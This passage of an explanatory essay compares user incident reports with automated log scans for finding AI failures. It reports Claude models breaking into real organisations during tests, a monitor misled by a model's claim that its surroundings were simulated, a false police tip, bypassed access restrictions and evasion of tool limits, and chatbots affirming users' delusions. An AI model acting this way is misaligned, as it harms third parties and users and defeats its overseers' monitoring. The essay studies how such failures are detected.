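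A developer should therefore check a model's account of what it did against the transcript and treat its account of why as a hypothesis. Engineers can test that hypothesis by running the task again without the supposed cause. Suppose the invoice agent reports that it left a note for later runs to skip a check because the check kept timing out. Engineers can repair the check and see whether the agent still leaves the note. Nobody can re-run the Monterey flight, so in this respect a model's explanation is easier to test than a pilot's.

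Even a low rate of false admissions would be a burden if the developer asked for a confession after every interaction. At a billion interactions a day, a 1 percent rate would produce 10 million false reports daily.

### When writing a report costs almost nothing

Someone who spends half an hour writing a report to NASA usually has something to report. Language models remove that filter by letting people write reports with little effort, and programs that collect reports of security flaws in software have already received many low-quality ones as a result.

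The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations and a small team of maintainers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, gives the figures in *The pressure* and earlier posts on the same blog. Curl began offering bounties for vulnerabilities in April 2019 and confirmed 87 of them at a cost of just over $100,000. The share of submissions that were real fell from more than 15 percent to fewer than 5 percent in 2025, as people sent in flaws that AI tools had invented. Maintainers then had to read more than 20 reports to find one real vulnerability.

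According to the news site LWN, Stenberg first tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI. That worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. It also left HackerOne, a platform for handling them, for GitHub's system, but returned in March because GitHub's lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports.

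The false reports dwindled, and then many good ones arrived. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg, says that the confirmed share had returned to 15 to 16 percent and that nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, explained that many of the rest described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. For each real vulnerability, someone had to write a patch, work out which release had introduced the flaw and publish an advisory. Stenberg was spending almost every day on this work.

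The maintainers responded by refusing all vulnerability reports during July, as announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg judged that the break had gone fine, although he could not yet rule out that attackers had gained from it. The backlog he had feared did not appear. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of them a confirmed low-severity flaw. *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026* reported that the rate stayed low the following week, when the team banned a reporter whose AI had badly misled him.

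Closing the form permanently would have been dangerous. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg explains that the team brought its October release forward by a few weeks because one report revealed a "rather significant" flaw.

Some other schemes had similar trouble, but HackerOne's figures for 2025 showed reports to Ruby, Node and Rails flat or slightly falling while curl's rose. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, most of them false or poor, and that the software company Nextcloud paused its bounties in April. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, also stopped taking submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne as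 saying that AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them. Node.js, which relied on that money, ended its rewards but still accepts reports, according to its *discontinuing security bug bounties*.

An AI developer could have models read a flood of reports like this. That would have helped curl in 2025, when most of the work was disproving false reports. It would have helped much less in spring 2026, when the maintainers spent their time fixing flaws that the reports had described correctly. Progress then depended on how fast they could make repairs, so more reports, however good, would only have lengthened the queue.

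Stenberg's own answer, in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), is to ask reporters for a short opening paragraph written by a human, a script that triggers the flaw and, if possible, a patch. He does not mind if AI found the flaw. An AI developer could similarly require a link to the transcript, and have software confirm that the conversation took place and repeat the request before a person reads the report. This would stop many invented complaints. But repeating the request would show only that the chatbot miscopies the medication chart, and the developer would still have to take the woman's word for the two extra doses and the blood tests.

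## Can automated scans find rare failures among billions of transcripts?

After someone reports a miscopied medication chart, a developer can search its logs for others. Without a report, the developer has to start from a general description of harm. Serious failures are also rare, so most of the transcripts flagged by even a good classifier will be harmless.

Suppose a day's billion interactions include 1,000 serious failures. A classifier with 95 percent sensitivity would flag 950 of them. With 99.9 percent specificity, it would also wrongly flag one in every 1,000 harmless interactions, or about a million in total. Reviewers would have to read about 1,050 flagged transcripts for every real failure.

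The share of flagged cases that are real is the classifier's precision:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table keeps the same classifier and the same billion interactions, and changes only how common the problem is.

| Prevalence | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.5 million | 990,000 | 91% |
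| 1 in 10,000 | 95,000 | about 1 million | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 950 | about 1 million | 0.1% |

A classifier that works very well for studying undeserved praise would therefore flag far more transcripts than the staff could read if it were used to find something that happens once in a million interactions. At ten minutes a transcript, reading a million flagged transcripts in a day would take almost 21,000 people, ten times as many as the 100,000 voluntary reports in the earlier example would require. For half the flags to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless interaction in a million.

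Even so, such a classifier would be useful. A staff of 22 could read about 1,050 randomly chosen flagged transcripts a day and find roughly one real case. Without the classifier, the same people reading transcripts at random would find one about every two and a half years. One example a day is plenty if the 1,000 failures all have the same cause, but far too few if every failure is different or if each one leaves somebody in need of help.

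### Adding a second stage

A second classifier of equal quality, run only on the transcripts the first one flagged, looks like a solution that needs little compute. It would keep about 900 of the 950 real cases and only about 1,000 of the million false alarms. Nearly half the remaining flags would be real, and about 40 people could read them all. The two stages together would miss about 100 of the 1,000 failures.

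Those figures assume that the stages err independently, so that a harmless transcript the first classifier flags is no more likely than any other harmless transcript to be flagged by the second. In practice it is often more likely, because the first stage's false alarms are the harmless transcripts that look most like the problem. For example, a language model that applies the same definition of violence as Anthropic's safety classifiers might also flag combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

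Suppose 100,000 of the million false alarms are games and fiction of this kind, and the second stage misjudges half of them. That stage would then pass on about 51,000 harmless transcripts instead of 1,000, and reading the flagged transcripts would take about 1,080 people instead of 40.

Developers can reduce the overlap by having the two stages examine different evidence. For example, a simple program could check which websites an agent contacted, and a language model could then read what the agent did there. Two language models that read the same text with similar instructions are much more likely to make the same mistakes.

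### What an empty sample can rule out

Random sampling avoids the flood of false alarms, but it works badly for rare problems. If a problem affects a share *p* of interactions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen interactions are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

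Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

If careful reviewers find no case in 100,000 random transcripts, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At a billion interactions a day, that would be 30,000 cases daily.

To show that a problem occurs less than once in a million interactions, a developer would need three million random transcripts without a single case. Reading those would take 500,000 hours, so a model would have to do most of it. This calculation holds only if the reader recognises every case. If the model recognises only half, the upper limit on the problem's rate doubles from 3 / *n* to 6 / *n*, where *n* is the number of transcripts.

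### How Anthropic found four incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that two days later the company began a large scan of its own test records for similar events. By the following day, it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test.

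The review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Six of them, about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents. The models were supposed to be attacking fictional companies on an isolated network, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, knew that the network was connected to the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

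The July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. Staff came across the missed set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the outside evaluator that was to investigate the incidents. They scanned it and found a fourth incident, from January.

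Engineers measure a classifier's sensitivity on the transcripts they give it, so the figure doesn't account for relevant transcripts that nobody gathered. This seems to have been the problem that the August discovery exposed. Even a classifier with perfect sensitivity would have missed the fourth incident if it had run only on the July selection.

Anthropic then ran a much broader scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, including all those from the team that tests its models' most dangerous abilities, many from tests unrelated to hacking, and records from training. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent), which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

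By then the four incidents consisted of seven runs, so Claude had to review about 1.3 million transcripts for each relevant run. People could not have reviewed that many. Each of the seven runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and one contained 1,881 actions. The two stages also used different kinds of evidence, which should have made shared errors less common.

The result is reassuring about other break-ins of the same kind, but it is weaker evidence than a reader might assume from the figure of 481 million. Finding all four known incidents is a good sign, though a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the scan. The first stage looked for internet addresses, so Claude would never have seen a serious failure that left none.

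The rule of three doesn't help here because the transcripts were not a random sample of ordinary use. Nearly half a billion test and training records could contain no further break-ins even if customers' conversations contained thousands of wrong drug doses.

### Monitors that fail for the same reason

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor searches stored transcripts in two stages: a Claude model reads them, and a filter checks what the model flags. It would have caught two of the attacks, and in one of those it flagged about half of the actions. In the third attack, by Claude Mythos 5, it flagged about 1 percent of the actions and would probably have missed the incident.

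Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50 percent of the actions. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might well have made the same mistake, so adding it would have improved detection less than its average sensitivity implied.

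However, removing the reasoning from every transcript could hide other attacks. Anthropic found that the same monitor would probably have missed one of the other attacks if the model had not noticed the harm it was causing and written about it. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and review anything that either version flags. This would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

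Monitors built for different purposes missed different incidents. Claude Code's classifier, which judges each proposed action before it runs, would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, including many that the stored-transcript monitor accepted. It would have blocked only 7 percent of an internal research model's actions, but the stored-transcript monitor would have caught that model's attack. Together, the two monitors covered all three incidents, which supports using varied monitors, although three incidents are too few to show how often their errors overlap.

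Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers did best, flagging all three runs almost immediately. They probably reacted to the instructions, which openly described a hacking exercise. They would presumably have flagged most legitimate hacking tests for the same reason, so they would not help in a search through 141,006 security tests. Anthropic does not use them in hacking tests because they flag so much.

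### A tip in a spam folder

At about 11:30 pm on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had instructed the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not ban submitting forms.

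Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the fullest account of the discovery. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, while reviewing old test transcripts. Anthropic had begun the review in July with its cybersecurity tests and left tests it considered "lower-risk", including this one, until last. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

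The police had raised no alarm because nobody there had read the tip. The website stored it, but the notification email went to spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only from Anthropic, then found it in their records and confirmed that the system had never forwarded it.

A detective who had opened the tip might not have reported an AI failure either. The tip had no name or contact details, and its author claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the web page gave no description of a suspect. A careful reader might have noticed the discrepancy, but would probably have blamed an unreliable witness. The model was also unlikely to report the failure. Anthropic thinks it was only producing example content for its task, in which case it would not have identified the tip as a failure.

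This case supports automated analysis, since the logs were the only source likely to reveal the tip, but it gives less support to the way Anthropic searched them. The wide scan in September looked first for signs of internet access, which would not have distinguished this run from others in the same test, because the test sent the model to live websites. Finding the tip required a person or program to check whether the model had submitted anything to a real organisation.

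Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists that question as one of four categories. The other three are running commands on a server through a software flaw, bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

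Low severity was a sensible reason to search these tests last, but searching them late meant failures could recur before they were found. The October disclosures also included the 20 visa applications submitted to the State Department. Novaknown cites a press report that one was submitted in May and the other 19 in August. A prompt review of the May submission might have prevented the rest.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a reasonable precaution for tests, but a developer can't do the same for customers whose agents need the web.

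### Turning one report into a search

Anthropic could have looked for unexpected internet access at any time, but it started after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI had learned some of what had happened from a victim that noticed an intrusion. The fourth incident was discovered because an outside evaluator needed transcripts. In both cases, the evidence was already in Anthropic's logs, and something outside the company prompted its staff to look.

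Outsiders prompted other discoveries that year. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had acted outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. When a failure is that common under particular conditions, an observer will see it in a few dozen runs, without a large scan.

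A single tip can be enough to reveal a problem. According to The Next Web, an outsider told Anthropic in April 2026 about a problem at its data-labelling vendors. The company confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

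A report helps partly by narrowing the search to a smaller set of logs where the problem is much more common. About one in 23,500 of the 141,006 runs in the July search was part of an incident. In the wider scan of 481 million transcripts, it was about one in 69 million. The example classifier, which raises one false alarm per 1,000 harmless transcripts, would produce about 141 false alarms in the first set and 481,000 in the second. At ten minutes each, two or three people could read 141 flagged cases in a day, though transcripts as long as these would take far longer.

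The same would be true of the pillbox report. Suppose users ask a chatbot to copy a medication chart into a timetable in 20,000 conversations a day, and 200 of the copies contain a dangerous error. An equally accurate classifier, built to compare charts with timetables, would flag 190 of the errors and about 20 correct copies. Engineers would know from the woman's report which conversations to search and what to compare.

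Her report would also provide an example for testing the search. If the new classifier failed to flag her conversation, something would be wrong with it. General instructions to look for "medical harm" don't include an example to test against.

Defenders of automated analysis can fairly reply that this dependence on outside prompts is partly habit. Anthropic said that real-time monitoring and more thorough log review could have revealed the problem sooner. It has since acted on this, and its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a classifier that stops a test if the model unexpectedly gets internet access or tries to break out. The company also ran monitors over recent internal tests and found several more misconfigurations that models had used, none of which had led to a break-in elsewhere.

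So a developer may need only one outside report of each kind of failure, after which software can scan for it continuously. Developers still have a strong reason to keep accepting reports, because new products and models will keep failing in new ways.

### Hiding known cases in the logs

The cases from 2026 don't show how many failures a scan misses, because nobody knows how many remain in the logs. Reviewers can find false alarms by reading flagged transcripts, but not the failures the scan missed. A developer could find out how much is missed by planting known failures in its logs and having a team search for them, without telling the team how many there are or what they look like.

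The organisers would take transcripts of real failures that had never been public, change the identifying details, and store them wherever such records normally accumulate. They should not put the transcripts straight into the folder that the scan reads, because the test would then miss the kind of mistake that hid Anthropic's fourth incident, when a batch of transcripts was left out of the search.

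Sixty planted cases of one kind of failure would be enough for a useful estimate. If the team found all of them, then by the rule of three the scan would miss no more than about 3 in 60 such failures, or 5 percent. If it found 45, the estimated sensitivity would be 75 percent, with a range of roughly 64 to 86 percent. The organisers would need a separate set of 60 for each kind of failure, since a scan that is good at finding break-ins may be poor at finding wrong doses.

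They should also limit the reading time, perhaps to what 20 people can do in a week, because a team with unlimited time could find nearly everything by flagging nearly everything. Most of the false alarms would be realistic because they would come from the developer's ordinary traffic.

To measure what reports add, the organisers could run the search with two teams. One would get only general instructions to look for serious harm. The other would also get one short narrative report about a single case of each kind. The number of extra cases the second team found would show how much one person's account helps a scan, and if there were few or none, reports would have little value as a guide to searching.

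Planted cases have to be failures that somebody already knows about, so the test would probably make the scan look better than it is. The organisers could reduce this bias by choosing failures that people first reported after the engineers had finished building the scan.

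## What logs leave out and what people do not report

Planted cases can show how well a team searches a developer's records. Some harms never enter those records, so even a perfect search would miss them.

### Harms with no transcript

Transcripts usually end before the conversation has had any consequences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot had led people into false beliefs or into actions that went against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent romantic interests, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately. The researchers could identify these cases only because the users returned to the same conversation and wrote about their regret. Otherwise, each transcript would have ended with a finished draft. A complaint in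 a new conversation could not have been linked to the draft, because the researchers analysed every conversation separately for privacy reasons.

The people who received those messages do not appear in the logs as users. In other conversations, Claude told users that their partners were abusive or narcissistic, and some users ended relationships on that basis. Some of these descriptions may have been accurate, but a partner who was wrongly described had no transcript to cite and probably did not know that a chatbot was involved. Mengesha and colleagues found a more serious example in the OECD's monitor of news coverage. The three distinct US cases they found there for 2025 count as four instances of harm, presumably because one was a murder-suicide in which someone other than the user died.

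Developers also receive no logs when people run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available local models could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would have no transcripts to search, and the first evidence would probably come from the owners of infected computers. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which would presumably include companies that build products on open models.

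Even on their own services, developers delete records after a time or agree never to keep them, as Anthropic does for some business customers. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether the problems they had found were becoming more common, but they could not draw a random sample from the previous year because Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited period. They instead used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer.

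Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers could not say why. Claude's behaviour might have changed, people might have become more open about their troubles, or different people might have started rating conversations. A random sample of old conversations would have ruled out the last explanation, but the only year-long record was of conversations users had chosen to give feedback on.

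### Who may look at the logs

The developer also decides who else can read its logs. An outsider who suspects that the developer's scan missed something normally has to rely on the developer's account of the records. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside assessors inspect internal records.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it wanted evaluators to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.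 But Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

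OpenAI's access is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named four assessors, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control.
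- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on site, of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

METR's task comes closest to checking what automated analysis misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR sample transcripts and monitoring records from that run, set its own priorities within it, and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

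Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, an employee's narrative report of something that went wrong is harder to publish than a pattern in the logs. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In addition, Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

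OpenAI's first assessments cover training and internal use, so they will not measure how often ChatGPT gives customers the wrong dose for a medication. To study ordinary conversations, outside researchers still depend on arrangements like Anthropic's spring studies with Stanford, Oxford and METR.

### Harms that users rate highly

Logs partly make up for these gaps by including conversations nobody would think to complain about. A January 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues gives the best evidence of how many such conversations there might be.

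The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment by identifying conversations that could lead to one of those outcomes. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, or a user might rely on Claude for moral judgements or hand over decisions in many areas of life.

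The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one step of a human's. This is a lenient test, because it counts moderate and severe as agreement. The filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

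The most common severe problem was potential distortion of a user's view of reality, in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, the researchers calculate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Severe cases of the other two kinds occurred at rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up some 40 percent of use.

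The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. Users had adopted a distorted belief and apparently acted on it in 0.048 percent of conversations (roughly 720 in the whole sample), and had taken an action they seemed to regret in 0.018 percent (roughly 270). The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. They think all these figures are probably lower bounds, because a user may act on bad advice and never return to say so, or may never recognise it as bad.

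To see what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated. For all three kinds, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings were also above average when the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that the user had acted against their own values or made a value judgement that conflicted with them.

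A user reporting scheme would therefore tend to receive complaints from people who regretted sending a text message, but not from people whom Claude had convinced that intelligence agencies were watching them. Most users who had adopted such beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. Some would probably describe Claude as the only one who had taken them seriously. Adding buttons or shortening the form would not produce reports from people who think they have been helped.

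In some respects, the ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Each one applies to a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who do not. A conversation with the potential for harm may also cause none, since a person who asks for help wording a breakup message may be right to send it. But if users had found these conversations unpleasant, the ratings should have shown some sign of it. Similar ratings helped produce the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025.

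A spouse or friend might notice a problem that the user does not. This is the best argument for letting relatives report, as Dai and colleagues propose, although relatives often lack access to the transcript and may not know which chatbot was responsible.

### From fourteen database entries to millions of conversations

People may also recognise a harm but not report it, because it is too private or because they are unable to fill in a form. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how large this reporting gap was for chatbots and self-harm in the US. Their database search had found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They then estimated how many conversations had actually gone wrong, including those in which the chatbot simply failed to discourage self-harm.

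No company publishes the number of people in the US who use chatbots each week, so the researchers estimated it from other figures. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers assumed steady growth between those dates and took 18 percent of users to be in the US. To cover all chatbots, they divided the result by OpenAI's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75 percent to about 60 percent. For January 2024 this gives 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75, or about 34 million people. For December 2025 the estimate was 243 million.

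Next, they applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. They assumed this rate held for every chatbot and every week of both years, with one conversation per person per week. That comes to about 51,000 conversations a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end.

They took the failure rate from OpenAI's results on difficult test conversations. They assumed that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in 60 percent of cases until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October, and that other chatbots failed at the same rates.

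| | 2024 | 2025 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Share that failed | 60% | 33% | 0.55 |
| Failing conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Entries per million failing conversations | 0.8 | 3 | 3.6 |

Harm per exposure fell by just under half, but exposure tripled, so total harm rose by about two thirds. A chatbot could likewise become safer for each user while the number of people it fails grows.

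If the estimates are right, most of the sixfold increase in database entries came from a higher reporting rate, but someone who saw only the database would have concluded that the harm itself had grown sixfold. Even in 2025, the database had only one entry for every 333,000 failing conversations, and only six of the twelve entries described an individual's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

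The absolute numbers are unreliable. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were hard, so 60 percent is probably much too high for ordinary ones. If all the true rates were a tenth as high, there would have been 240,000 failing conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The database would have held only one entry for every 33,000 failing conversations in 2025, so the conclusion about under-reporting would still hold.

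The trend is more reliable than the totals because an error that affects both years equally cancels out. It still depends on whether the improvement in tests also occurred in ordinary conversations and in products popular with teenagers, such as Character.AI, for which Mengesha and colleagues had no comparable data. After allowing for rough uncertainties in each figure, they estimate a 59 percent chance that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell, and a 10 percent chance that both rose. In the remaining 32 percent of their simulations, at least one trend was too flat to classify.

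A failing response is also a much broader category than an injury. News stories, and therefore the database, mostly cover conversations that ended in physical harm or a lawsuit. The few cases that become public therefore tend to include the outcome, which the logs lack, but they leave out millions of conversations that the logs contain. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that individual reporting is not enough for harms this private or diffuse, and that the numbers have to come from surveys and company data.

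### Estimating what both sources miss

When two sources cover the same events, their overlap can give an estimate of how many events neither has caught. Biologists count fish this way. They tag and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch carries tags. If the sources find *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases and *m* cases appear in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose that in one month an automated scan finds 200 real failures, users report 50, and 25 failures appear in both groups. The scan caught half of the failures that users reported. If it also caught half of those that nobody reported, its 200 cases are half of all failures, so the estimated total is *N* = 200 × 50 / 25 = 400. Together the two sources found 225 different failures, so both missed about 175. The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 25, and its 95 percent range is about 300 to 500.

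The method requires both sources to cover the same system and period, and reports to be matched correctly to transcripts. It also assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that a failure is equally likely to appear in the scan whether or not a user reports it. This will often be false for AI systems, because conspicuous failures are easier for both software and people to notice.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 failures, of which 100 are obvious, such as a chatbot insulting a user, and 900 are subtle, such as a slightly wrong dose. The scan catches 90 percent of the obvious failures and 10 percent of the subtle ones, for a total of 180. Users report half of the obvious failures and 1 percent of the subtle ones, for a total of 59. About 46 failures appear in both sources. The formula gives 180 × 59 / 46, or about 231 failures, less than a quarter of the true number. Estimating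 each kind of failure separately would fix the problem here, but an analyst would first have to know which kinds exist.

If a classifier blocks obvious failures before users see them, however, users will mostly report those it missed. The overlap will then be small and the estimated total too high.

In March 2026, OpenAI said that its automated monitor for coding agents used inside the company had flagged everything that employees had reported, and more. So *m* equals *n*₂, the number of employee reports, and the formula reduces to *N* = *n*₁, which, taken at face value, means that the monitor had found every case.

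A monitor that misses most misbehaviour could easily produce the same result. Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times, 100 of them conspicuously. The monitor catches all 100 conspicuous cases and 100 of the others, and employees report 20 cases, all conspicuous. Every employee report is among the monitor's 200 flags, so the formula estimates a total of 200 × 20 / 20 = 200 cases, although the monitor has missed 800.

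Even for the kinds of misbehaviour that employees notice, 20 reports with no misses by the monitor would be modest evidence. By the rule of three, the monitor could still be missing up to 15 percent of such cases. If some employees reported a case because they had seen the monitor's alert, the overlap would be even weaker evidence. OpenAI's finding is good evidence that employees were not regularly catching things that the monitor missed, but it is almost no evidence about misbehaviour that neither would notice.

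Monitors appear to do less well in cloud services for generative AI, where people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents, according to a 2025 analysis by Yan and others cited by Sidhu and colleagues. Many of these incidents were probably outages and other technical faults, which users notice quickly, so the share may be different for bad advice. The percentage also cannot be used in the overlap formula, because it counts each incident under one source and does not show how many both people and monitors would have found.

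### Comparing reports and logs from one system

A direct comparison would be much more conclusive than either of these findings. Outside assessors would collect both user reports and the developer's scan results for one chatbot over a set period, say three months. The reporting and scanning teams would not see each other's cases until the period ended. Otherwise the engineers would tune the scan to the reports, which is sensible in daily work but would ruin the comparison.

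People who reported a problem would agree to let the assessors find their conversation. Reviewers would then judge all the reported and flagged cases together, without knowing the source of each, and sort the real ones by whether they appeared only in the reports, only in the scan, or in both. They would sort each kind of harm separately so that a handful of wrong doses would not be overlooked among hundreds of insults.

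Assessors would also need a random sample of conversations that neither incident reports nor log analysis had picked out, with clinicians or other specialists checking the answers. This would test the overlap estimate for common harms, because random sampling does not favour conspicuous cases. The sample would contain too few cases of rare harms, so the assessors would have to plant some.

None of this would reveal harm that doesn't appear in the transcripts. To find such harm, the assessors could contact a random group of consenting users a month later and ask what they had done with the chatbot's answers. They could also accept reports from relatives, doctors and other people who had never used the chatbot, and record how many of these reports they could not match to any conversation. Neither step would cover models that people run on their own computers. Studying those would require the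 users' help.

If the reports contained almost nothing that the scan had missed, and the follow-up interviews found little unrecorded harm, a developer would have good reason to spend its money on better scans. If a large share of the serious cases appeared only in reports, the developer could not claim that its logs were enough. A mixed result seems most likely, with scans finding far more cases of undeserved praise and reports identifying most of the injuries.

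The agreements OpenAI announced in November do not include this kind of study. The study would require access to customers' conversations, which raises harder privacy questions than access to training runs. The company would also have to agree in advance that it could redact examples but not the number of cases in each group, since those numbers would reveal few trade secrets but might be very embarrassing.

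## What other fields learned from using reports and automated data together

Airlines, hospitals, drug regulators, the US car-safety agency and Microsoft have collected people's reports alongside automated data about the same systems, in some cases for decades. A study of three hospitals made a comparison similar to the one just proposed for a chatbot. How much the reports added depended largely on what the automated data measured.

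### Flight recorders and crews

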